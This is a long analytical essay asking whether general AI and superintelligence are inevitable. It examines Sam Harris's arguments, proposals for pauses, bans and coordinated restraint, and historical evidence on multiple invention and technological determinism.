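# Is Progress Toward General AI Inevitable? The Arguments and the Evidence

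## What it means to call general AI inevitable

To call general AI inevitable is to claim that someone will build it no matter what people decide. General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual tasks. People often make the same claim about superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Believers usually argue that such systems are too valuable to forgo and that a country that held back would only let its rivals overtake it. Sceptics reply that people choose each step toward general AI and could choose otherwise.

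These systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, a developer's computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights bit by bit to reduce the model's errors. Pretraining is the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, and it takes the most money and time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

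Frontier models can now do some work that the best human specialists could not. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and a day later the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's model. By his own account, summarised in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project toward a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof is strong evidence about AI's ability in mathematics, where a computer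 can check the result, but weaker evidence about the many kinds of work whose results are harder to score, most of which general AI would also have to do.

American companies build the leading models. Chinese developers are rarely more than six to twelve months behind, according to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

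### Five claims in one word

A person who calls general AI inevitable may mean any of the following:

1. General AI is possible in principle.
2. Someone will build it some day, if civilisation lasts.
3. Someone will build it within a stated number of years.
4. No feasible policy could prevent it.
5. Restraint is therefore pointless, where restraint means a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that one could develop or deploy.

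Each step from one claim on the list to the next needs its own premise, though speakers often take it without noticing. Consider a bridge across the Bering Strait, from Alaska to Siberia. Even if engineers could build one, perhaps nobody will ever want to cross there badly enough to pay for it. If somebody will, given enough centuries, a ferry company still doesn't know whether to expect a bridge in the next twenty years. Now suppose that the American and Russian governments have signed the contracts and every forecaster expects traffic by 2046. The forecast may be excellent, but it assumes that neither government will cancel, and either still could. Even if both governments want the bridge so much that no campaign against it can win, a campaign might delay the work for ten years and get piers that survive an earthquake, making the bridge safer for the people who drive across.

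Real statements about AI skip the same steps. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, treats the line as a Silicon Valley mantra. Read literally, it means that whatever technology is possible will happen. But many possible things never happen, and those that do also require someone with a motive and the means to act on it.

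In practice, other speakers do accept one of the five claims and reject the next. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was close. In the same post he called the belief that it is inevitable "lazy thinking", and a day later he added that "this path is not inevitable", as ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports. These statements are consistent because he was forecasting where the industry would go on its present course, and he thinks its leaders could change that course.

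Amodei holds nearly the reverse combination. In his essay of 30 November 2026, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and human intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, includes both statements. So he thinks that nobody can stop the technology and also that holding back for a while is worthwhile. Only "infeasible" is a version of the inevitability claim, since "undesirable" is a judgement about whether general AI would be good, which a person could make while believing that a ban would work perfectly.

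Much depends on the word "feasible", because anyone who says that no feasible policy could prevent general AI is predicting future politics, and rather boldly. In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, Amy, a newcomer to LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss reasoning and AI, asked why people can't simply decide not to build general AI. Those who replied mostly agreed that in theory they can. One compared the problem to war, which people fail to give up even though it leaves nearly everyone worse off, and thought it intractably hard to get everyone to agree and to keep the agreement in private. Another was fairly confident that governments could coordinate if researchers produced evidence of the danger in time. The two disagreed about what governments would do under conditions that had not yet arisen, not about physics or computer science, and a policy that no legislature would consider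 this year may pass easily after an accident.

The claim that restraint is pointless is the weakest of the four steps. It assumes that restraint is useful only if it prevents general AI forever, and Amodei's six weeks are a counterexample if the security work succeeds. The Convivial Society, a technology newsletter, finds it curious that people who profess certainty about AI still use their power and wealth to make sure it arrives. If no decision could affect the outcome, their spending would be as pointless as anyone else's restraint. They can fairly reply that they spend in order to be first, or to build it well. But then people's decisions do affect who builds general AI and how carefully, and restraint can affect both. A believer could still argue that restraint by careful developers does harm because it hands the lead to careless ones. This objection is serious, but it applies only when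 one party restrains itself alone, and it assumes that restraint has consequences.

### Inevitable within how many years?

In *On Inevitability* (2026), the writer Fernando Borretti proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. He argues that "inevitable" with no date covers the whole future of humanity, and that almost anything will happen over so long a period, including human extinction. Under his proposal, a speaker would have to say, for example, that general AI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. Listeners can dispute a claim like that, and it can be checked once the years have passed.

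He thinks it reasonable to suppose that engineers will eventually improve on the brain's design, since evolution cannot plan ahead or easily undo a bad choice. He also finds it plausible that fast, cheap and clever machines would eventually outcompete slow and expensive humans. But he denies that any of this is a reason to build superintelligence today, and he compares that argument to reasoning that since one must die some day, one might as well die now.

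The comparison assumes that building superintelligence is bad, but its point holds without that assumption. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases will want it soon because of the cures, and would want it just as much if its eventual arrival were in doubt. The claim that it will happen eventually therefore supports neither side.

General AI could be almost certain eventually without being likely soon, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If the chance that someone builds it is 2 per cent in any year in which it does not yet exist, the chance that it exists after n years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 18 per cent after ten years, 64 per cent after fifty and 98 per cent after two hundred. If a treaty halves the yearly chance to 1 per cent, the three figures fall to 10, 39 and 87 per cent. Over two centuries the treaty makes only a modest difference, and a person with that horizon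 might well call general AI inevitable, but over fifty years it turns a likely event into an unlikely one. The real yearly chance is surely not constant, and in 2026 it may be far above 2 per cent, but the gap between the two horizons doesn't depend on the exact figure. The claim that someone will build general AI some day also assumes that the yearly chance doesn't shrink too fast. If it does, say because a ban becomes a taboo, the total chance can stay well short of certainty however long one waits.

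Borretti then argues that general AI is not 5-inevitable. His evidence is mostly that very few companies and people can advance the frontier, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and that only the United States and China are in the race. If he is right, governments would have few targets to regulate, which counts against the claim that no policy could work. This evidence counts much less against the forecast. Someone could accept every fact he cites and still expect general AI within five years because they think no government will use the power it has.

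His notation therefore needs a second blank. A speaker has to give both the number of years and the conditions, meaning what people do in that time. "Within ten years, if nothing much changes" is an ordinary forecast. "Within ten years, under any policy that governments could realistically adopt" is the strong form of the inevitability claim, and evidence for the forecast does not necessarily support it. Even people who sound absolute usually attach some condition. The writer and podcaster Sam Harris, for example, makes an exception for a disaster that wrecks civilisation. Hedges also change the claim. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, but saying that it "may" arrive does not settle whether it is inevitable.

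### Stopping, delaying and redirecting

Restraint can mean several different proposals, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the others. After Wang's post, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked Congress both to pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A pause would temporarily stop some or all development, while the ban she wants has no end date. Anthropic's delay is a small pause of one activity at one company, and it is only partial because smaller-scale research continues there, according to UA.News.

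Redirection means that developers carry on but build something else. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would go further. His essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at about the human level, and it recommends powerful tools instead of a "successor species". A limit at or above the human level might allow general AI but block superintelligence, so one could be easier to avoid than the other. An argument that nobody can prevent one of them therefore needs further support before it applies to the other.

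Who holds back also matters. Restraint is unilateral when one country or company holds back while its rivals continue, as in Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's leaders say they did the same in September 2026, when they paused training and testing of their most capable models, and that this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether rival developers keep comparable standards.

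Coordinated restraint is restraint that rivals agree on and can check. Without this checking, called verification, each side has to trust a competitor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, so a rival who wanted to match the delay would have to take Anthropic's word for it. Altman and Brockman have so far offered only an invitation to coordinate. They want shared limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind, but Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not settle who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

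This distinction is the most important one for assessing the common argument that if one country stops, China (or America) will not. That may be a good reason for a country not to stop alone, but it is not a reason to reject an agreement under which both stop, unless one also claims that no such agreement could be reached or enforced.

### The two main arguments

The argument from value is that people will build general AI because its benefits would be so large. OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence* gives as its first reason for building the technology that it will lead to a much better world than people can now imagine. One person who answered Amy argued that every increase in capability brings rewards right up to the point of extinction, so developers have a reason to continue at each step. Borretti objects that the gains from superintelligence might not go to humans at all,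 and that rich societies have already given up valuable technologies, such as nuclear power, out of fear. The first objection will persuade only people who share his fear, and many developers plainly don't. The second is historical. If states and societies have repeatedly forgone things of great value, value alone doesn't make a technology unstoppable. The record of independent invention, however, supports the case for inevitability, because if several people tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, one inventor's refusal changes little.

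The argument from competition works even if neither side is optimistic about general AI, as long as each fears that the other will build it first. The forum post *What if we just didn't build AGI* ranks this fear among the main pressures on governments to accelerate, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had already used it to argue against prohibition in a 1993 essay. Borretti answers that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and that neither side gains by destroying itself. Whether that is enough to prevent a race depends on what each side believes about the danger and about the other, and on whether each can see what the other is doing. Researchers can use game theory to work out which beliefs lead to a race, and experiments and war games to study how people behave in one. The most direct evidence is how AI developers and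 governments have behaved since the race began, though it covers only a few years. Surveys and forecasts record what people expect, which is good evidence about when general AI might arrive but much poorer evidence about whether anyone could prevent it.

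## Sam Harris's argument that only catastrophe could stop progress

In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris asked his audience to imagine two doors. Behind the first, hardware and software stop getting better, while behind the second, people keep improving their machines until the machines are smarter than they are. He suggested that a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact could put humanity behind the first door, and added, as a joke, Justin Bieber becoming president. He concluded that only something that would "destroy civilization as we know it" could permanently stop people from improving their technology.

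The reasoning behind the doors comes later in the talk, where he says that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible, "much less inevitable", must reject one of three assumptions. With the connecting steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems. Brains are only matter, so matter can be generally intelligent.
2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines, because intelligence is their most valuable resource.
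3. Any rate of improvement, if it continues, eventually gives machines general intelligence.
4. Humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.
5. So people will eventually build superintelligence, whether progress is fast or slow.

In *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, Davey (2016) presents the assumptions as grounds for recognising that superintelligent AI is inevitable. Harris uses the word himself near the end of the talk, but he means the talk as a warning. He thinks someone will build superintelligence some day, though he gives no date. He wants something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and build the technology safely, so he plainly doesn't think human effort is pointless.

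### Does any progress lead to superintelligence?

Harris's safest claim is that intelligence is physical. A critic could say that brains do something digital computers cannot copy, but would then have to say what it is. Harris also points out that many machines already outperform people at narrow tasks. The claim shows only that general AI is possible in principle.

Harris's claim that any progress is enough is mathematically false. Suppose a machine scores 50 on a scale where a typical human scores 100, and it gains 20 points this year and half as much each year after. It improves every year but never reaches 90. Progress in a narrow ability also need not lead to general intelligence, just as a century of better pocket calculators would not have produced a machine that could run a hospital.

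Neither gap weakens Harris's argument much in 2026. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the AI company DeepMind, says in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that the frontier is accelerating. He notes that since 2022 models have come to invent fewer facts, then to reason, and then to act as agents. These gains broaden what models can do, and they don't look like progress slowing toward a ceiling below the human level. Still, Harris is extrapolating from a trend, though he presents his conclusion as following from his assumptions.

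The claim about the peak matters only for superintelligence, since general AI needs no more than human ability. Harris also imagines a machine as able as a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits are about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he concludes that the machine would do 20,000 years of the team's work in a week. That figure is unreliable, because a single thought may take an enormous number of circuit operations, and a fast thinker must still wait for cells to grow and for patients in a drug trial to recover. But his argument needs a much smaller speedup. A machine that thought like a good research team at only twenty times the speed, and that its owner could copy freely, would outdo any human team at work that needs no waiting. The doubtful part of the argument is the claim that people will keep improving AI.

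### What the two doors leave out

Harris's first door represents an end to all progress in computing, which hardly anyone who opposes general AI wants. Neither of his doors includes the possibility that a government could ban systems above some level of general capability while chip makers, weather forecasters and drug designers continued their work.

Nate Sharpe's 2025 essay *What if we just didn't build AGI* describes one way to draw the line, borrowed from Anthony Aguirre. An AI system can be autonomous, general or intelligent, and developers could combine any two of these properties but never all three. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is only intelligent. Self-driving cars are intelligent and autonomous. Sharpe classed large language models as intelligent and general but not as agents that plan. That classification is now out of date, because developers added autonomy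 to the same kind of model within a year. By April 2026 Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a frequent critic of the industry, was describing small businesses that run on teams of AI agents on Sam Harris's podcast, Making Sense (2026).

Sam Harris's argument is stronger if ordinary improvements can turn permitted systems into general AI, because a ban on general AI would then have to restrict some work that looks harmless. Cheaper chips make the ban harder to enforce, because more organisations can afford to break it. Sharpe concedes that the same hardware, algorithms and data serve both useful AI and dangerous general AI. A selective ban is therefore harder to enforce than a ban on, say, one poison. But governments could respond by also restricting the largest chips or computing centres, which would still fall far short of ending all progress in computing.

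Harris thinks people will keep improving AI because they want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer, understand economies and improve climate science. Obsolete calls a version of this argument, that general AI is just too useful not to build, perhaps the most common reply to people who ask whether anyone should build it. But the argument leaves out the possible harm. People forgo many things they want and could have because the consequences would be too bad, and superintelligence, on Harris's own account, may lead to destruction.

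In an earlier essay, which the Daily Beast republished, Harris wrote that the only thing "nearly as scary" as building general AI is not building it, which would leave humanity to face disease, climate change and economic instability without help. Taken literally, though, "nearly" means that building it is more frightening, so anyone who shared his ranking would have a reason to hold back. The essay gives a better argument for expecting people to go ahead anyway. Harris says that the most dangerous innovations in AI, unlike those in synthetic biology, are also the most tempting, commercially and ethically, because the most powerful methods, such as letting a system improve itself, are also the riskiest. If that is right, a ban on general AI would require people to give up the most attractive part of the technology. Sharpe replies that advanced narrow AI might achieve much of what people want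 from general AI. Nobody knows how much, but if it could achieve nearly all of it, Harris's argument from value would lose most of its force.

### Disasters, decisions and the pandemic

Harris asks what could stop people from improving their machines and lists disasters, along with a joke about Justin Bieber becoming president. People would not choose any of these disasters as a way to stop AI progress. A nuclear war would be a government's decision, but no government would start one to slow the computer industry. Harris omits laws, treaties, boycotts by researchers and refusals by investors to fund the work, so his list cannot show that such measures would fail.

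In his talk, Harris says that people will eventually build general intelligence "unless we are interrupted", which leaves room for interruptions other than catastrophe. TED's edited text, *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us* (2016), omits that clause, so the argument reads as more absolute than the one he gave on stage.

The Covid-19 pandemic began within four years of the talk. It killed millions of people, emptied offices and universities, and contributed to a worldwide shortage of computer chips, but AI development continued. OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT descends, in May 2020, when much of the world was under lockdown. AlphaFold 2 won the main protein-prediction contest that November, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

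Compute also grew. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, it processes. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, had 540 billion weights and trained on 780 billion tokens. By this estimate, PaLM's training used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3's had less than two years earlier.

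Harris can fairly count AI's continued progress through Covid in his favour. He claimed that a pandemic would have to be bad enough to end civilisation to stop progress, and Covid was not. However, no government tried to stop AI research in 2020, so the pandemic does not show what would happen if one did. Many governments did close schools, borders and entire industries within weeks, even though people valued them highly, because they feared the alternative. This counts against the assumption that people always do what is valuable if they can, but the closures were temporary, and Harris's claim was about stopping permanently.

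### How long would restraint have to last?

Harris's argument depends heavily on the word "permanently". Even most of the disasters he describes might not stop progress permanently. If a nuclear war left a few million survivors and some libraries, their descendants could be making computer chips again within a few centuries. Only extinction, or a collapse from which nobody recovered, would end progress for good. Because Harris's standard is so high, it is unsurprising that laws and treaties don't meet it.

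A calculation with invented numbers shows how reliable a ban on general AI would have to be. Suppose every country has agreed not to build it, and the agreement has a fixed chance p of failing in any year. The chance that it survives n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 per cent, the agreement has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. If p is 0.5 per cent, it has about a 78 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and an 8 per cent chance of lasting five hundred. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, p would have to be about 0.07 per cent, and I don't know of any treaty that reliable.

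The yearly risk could rise as chips get cheaper. If it starts at 0.5 per cent and doubles every decade, the agreement has about a 20 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 78 per cent if the risk stays fixed. The risk could also fall if the ban becomes a taboo. If it starts at 5 per cent and halves every decade, the agreement has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and about a 36 per cent chance of lasting for ever, because almost all the danger comes early.

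Harris is right that permanent restraint is very hard, but it doesn't follow that only a catastrophe could hold progress back for decades. If an agreement on restraint broke down, governments could still repair it before anyone finished building general AI.

Even the bad agreement, with its 5 per cent yearly risk, lasts twenty years on average, and by Harris's own reasoning those years are worth having. He says that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely, and that fifty years is not much time for it. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an alien civilisation sends word that it will arrive in fifty years. Persuading the aliens to come twenty years later would be worthwhile even though they would still arrive.

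Delay would also do harm, some of it to people with the diseases that Harris wants to cure. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how dangerous general AI would be without it and on what people do with the time. But delay need not mean stagnation. *AI 2040*, a scenario from 2026, proposes a deal between the United States and China that would put off superintelligence until 2040. In the 80,000 Hours interview that Rodriguez and Cox present, this slowdown still feels faster than any period in human history, and only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Faster, Please! finds the scenario's economics absurd, especially its growth rates of 50 to 100 per cent a year. That objection is to the forecast of what the AI allowed under the deal would do, and slower growth would not by itself make the deal impossible.

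### What Harris has said since

Harris still expects superintelligence, but he has changed his account of what could alter its course. In *Can We Survive AI?* (Making Sense, September 2025), he told Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, that he was surprised that developers seemed to release anything useful at once. Yudkowsky's old thought experiments had assumed that a laboratory would keep a powerful system isolated and then decide whether to let it out. Seven months later, Harris had a counterexample to discuss. Anthropic had just announced a model that it judged unsafe for general release and was giving only to selected companies.

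In December 2025, in Making Sense's *More From Sam* (2025), Harris said that he was not talking about stopping the development of AI, which he did not think was "in the cards under any regime". He also said that a sane and competent American government would be pushing for a global approach and a way out of the arms race. He wanted the democracies to form an alliance strong enough to threaten China's place in their supply chains, and he said that they needed to be able to "hit the stop button somehow". These remarks are consistent if the button is for emergencies. But in 2016 he had compared AI to a train with no brake to pull, and he was now asking governments to create a way to stop it.

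In 2016 Sam Harris described a disaster that would stop progress by destroying the civilisation that produced it. By April 2026 he was considering a smaller one. He told Tristan Harris on Making Sense that a Chernobyl-scale event "might be the best-case scenario", because it could frighten American and Chinese leaders into negotiating. Such an event would change what governments decide, a kind of cause that his original list left out. However, he imagined the two countries collaborating to finish developing the technology safely, and he repeated that any continued progress would eventually produce machines more intelligent than people. He still thought that a short lead could win everything, and he asked how anyone could be slow and careful under those conditions.

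Sam Harris also said in that conversation that, in America at least, you could count on one or two hands the people whose minds would have to change to solve the coordination problem. This fits badly with his claim that a disaster is needed. An accident may be the most likely thing to change their minds, but other things could too. Tristan Harris thought that foresight might do it and complained that nobody had seriously tried. He pointed to the Bretton Woods conference, where hundreds of delegates spent a month working out a postwar economic order, and said that nobody had yet brought the relevant parties together in the same way to deal with AI.

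### Sharpe's reply that not building is a choice

Sharpe does not mention Harris, but in *What if we just didn't build AGI* he defends a choice that Harris's two doors leave out, which is to wait to build general AI until people are far more confident that it is safe. He argues that technology is the product of human choices and that waiting is a coherent and rational option. He cites past cases in which states or scientists held back, and he acknowledges their limits. Compliance would be harder to check for AI than for missile silos, the economic and military incentives may be much larger, and many of the agreements date from an unusually cooperative period between about 1963 and 1975.

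He also doesn't call for an immediate full pause. He draws on the researcher Carl Shulman's arguments that a pause does more good the closer it comes to general AI, and that a pause that achieved nothing would make later calls for one less credible. He would rather have governments agree now on which warning signs should trigger a global pause and how they would respond. In practice this is close to Harris's stop button, although the two men disagree about whether general AI is inevitable.

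Part of their disagreement lies in the word "we". Harris says we will build general AI if we can, and Sharpe says we could choose differently, but no single agent makes either choice. Sharpe admits he has not shown how to keep a critical mass of companies and countries off the dangerous paths. Shulman, commenting on the forum version of *What if we just didn't build AGI*, says the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies from racing to build AI that might overthrow the government, if they believe the risk is serious. He adds that they would need much stronger convictions to do this while competing with each other, and he opposes an early American pause without an agreement.

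Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, doubts that coordination is the main obstacle. Sharpe supposes that everyone might privately think the race is madness and still be afraid to slow down alone. Barnett replies that developers have a strong selfish reason to be careful, because if their AI destroyed the world they would die with everybody else. He thinks they press on because they judge the risks and benefits differently from their critics. If so, better evidence of danger could stop them without a treaty. Harris observes in Making Sense that leading developers put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 per cent and keep going, which counts against Barnett's view but doesn't refute it. Developers might accept that risk because they expect enormous benefits, even without rivals, or they might find it appalling and accept it because of their rivals.

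## Evidence from independent invention and theories of technological determinism

According to an old argument about technology, it would hardly matter if better evidence of danger made some developers stop. Every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. But once the earlier inventions exist and enough people want the result, somebody will combine them. If one inventor refuses, another will soon do it. On this view, somebody will build general AI once chips, data and algorithms are good enough.

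This argument belongs to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Scholars have criticised that view since at least the 1970s for understating how much social conditions shape technology, but Joyce (2023) observes in *New social relations of digital technology and the future of work* that it keeps coming back. It may persist partly because some of the evidence for it is good.

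### Inventions with more than one inventor

The classic evidence is a 1922 paper by the Columbia University sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently between 1420 and 1901. They found 148 (AcaWiki, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*). For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and at least six men claimed to be the first to apply electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

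The sociologist Robert Merton went further. He and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases, 179 of which had two discoverers and two of which had nine. In 1961 he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many results unpublished that other scientists later rediscovered. Merton also argued that the record hides many multiples, because a scientist who sees a rival's paper usually drops the work. Consistent with this, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes how scientists keep early work secret and publish too soon for fear that a competitor will get there first. But his theory is hard to refute, since he can explain any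 discovery made only once by supposing that the rivals gave up.

The number of cases also depends on what counts as the same invention. Ogburn and Thomas named five men whose supporters credited them with the steamboat. One of them, Jouffroy, ran a steamboat on the Saône in 1783. Another, Fulton, began his service on the Hudson in 1807 and could have learned from boats that others built in the 24 years between. Modern researchers can be stricter. INSEAD Knowledge describes a method that looks for "paper twins", similar papers that later scientists cite side by side to share the credit, though some twins are more alike than others. The looser standard is the right one for the question about AI, because someone who fears general AI would fear it even if its design differed from the one a cautious developer declined to build.

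The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Ogburn and Thomas looked for inventions with several inventors. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show that independent discovery is possible, but not how common it is. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* starts instead from about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looks for rival inventors of each. He calls multiple invention common, but his sample, too, contains only things that somebody invented. A machine that people could have built in 1850 but never tried to build left no patent or notebook, so nobody can list it. The record therefore supports the claim that inventions often have several inventors much better than the claim that every feasible invention gets made.

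Determinists can fairly reply that the missing inventions are mostly things few people wanted, while companies already spend enormous sums on general AI. That demand is a good reason to expect general AI, but it doesn't depend on the record of simultaneous inventions.

### Removing one team or most of them

Suppose that fifty teams work on a problem and that each has a 10 per cent chance of solving it within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent, and the chance of a multiple discovery, in which two or more succeed, is about 97 per cent. The chance of a solution falls only to 99.4 per cent if one team quits, but to 41 per cent if forty-five quit.

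Multiple discovery is good evidence that an invention would still have been made if any one of its inventors had not worked on it. A law, a treaty or a widely shared fear can stop many teams at once, though, and multiple discovery is not evidence that the invention would still have been made without nearly all of them.

Merton made much the same point about research grants. He accepted that multiples make a discovery look inevitable, but only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians usually do not know how many people tried and failed to solve a problem, so they cannot say how many competent people must work on it to make a solution likely by a given date. He warned that if funders cut that number to avoid duplication, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while, and he wanted governments to pay for more duplication. By the same reasoning,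 a government that wanted to prevent a discovery could reduce the number of people working on it. This would be easier with frontier AI than with most research, because frontier AI needs scarce specialists and a great deal of money.

Determinists answer that the number of capable teams will grow as chips get cheaper and methods spread. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as evidence that technology follows a fixed path, because such trends hold steady even when people try to shift them. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that each doubling took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips improved steadily because companies kept hiring. A determinist will say that companies did so because it was profitable, and that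 AI is profitable too. AI systems may also take over some of the specialists' work, so a shortage of people would matter less. Neither point supports determinism much if governments cut off the money or the computers.

Inventions can also come long after they become possible. In 1816 the French physician René Laennec invented the stethoscope by rolling some paper into a tube to listen to a patient's heart. Physicians had put their ears to patients' chests since antiquity, and craftsmen could have made them a hollow tube at any time. A defender of the theory might say that earlier doctors had less reason to want to hear better. Until about Laennec's day, doctors had not systematically connected sounds in the chest with the damage they found at autopsies.

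That is plausible, but a theory that explains every delay by a missing precondition, found afterwards, is compatible with any date of arrival. According to AcaWiki's summary, Ogburn and Thomas held that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist but also unknowable in advance. Nobody has a full list of the preconditions for general AI, so nobody can use the theory to predict when they will all exist. Still, the stethoscope came late mostly because hardly anyone was looking for it. Many people are trying to build general AI, so a long delay would have to come from technical difficulty or from a decision to hold back.

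### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) puts the determinist idea more carefully, as a claim about the long run. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". He counts a technology as possible if physical laws and material constraints allow it.

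Bostrom allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere or not at all, and that funding can change which capabilities come first. But he suggests that people will eventually obtain even neglected capabilities. They may stumble on an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort.

The dispute about general AI is largely about Bostrom's condition that "development efforts" continue. If the phrase means efforts to build general AI, his conjecture is close to a truism, because people who never stop trying to build something possible will probably succeed. Opponents of general AI want those efforts to stop, and the conjecture gives no reason to think they won't. Bostrom, however, means science and technology in general. A world that banned general AI but kept improving its medicines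 and microscopes would meet his condition, and he would expect the ban to fail eventually.

Read this way, the conjecture is a substantial claim, but he offers it as a conjecture and names two ways it could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though the rest of science continued. A lasting ban on general AI would be an example of the second.

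The obvious reply is that such an exception would have to last as long as science does, even as breaking the ban became cheaper. Like Harris's point about permanence, this argument is strong over centuries but much weaker over fifty years, because Bostrom's conjecture has no date. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability may never use it. A civilisation that knew how to build general AI but chose not to might therefore satisfy his conjecture and still be a counterexample to the claim that general AI is inevitable.

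### "The future of AI is already written"

Matthew Barnett, who had commented on Sharpe's essay, has since co-written a much bolder statement. With Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil he founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that people will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same route, whatever they choose now. Bostrom allows the order to vary more than they do. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow but cannot stop from reaching the bottom. They think that AI agents that replace workers will beat tools that help them. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

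Proponents of technological determinism point to simultaneous inventions. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain, for example, reportedly first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Proponents also point to similar developments in societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separate from Europe for more than 10,000 years, but like the Spanish they had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a concept of zero.

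The two societies also differed in ways that the essay does not mention. The Aztecs had no iron tools, ocean-going ships or carts, although people in the region had long made small wheeled figures. The Inca ruled millions of people without a written script and kept records on knotted cords. Determinists have a good explanation for the lack of carts, since Mexico had no animals to pull them, and the essay claims only rough convergence. But people in the Old World had worked iron for more than two thousand years before Cortés sailed. If convergence can be that rough, it is no basis for predicting what anyone will build this century.

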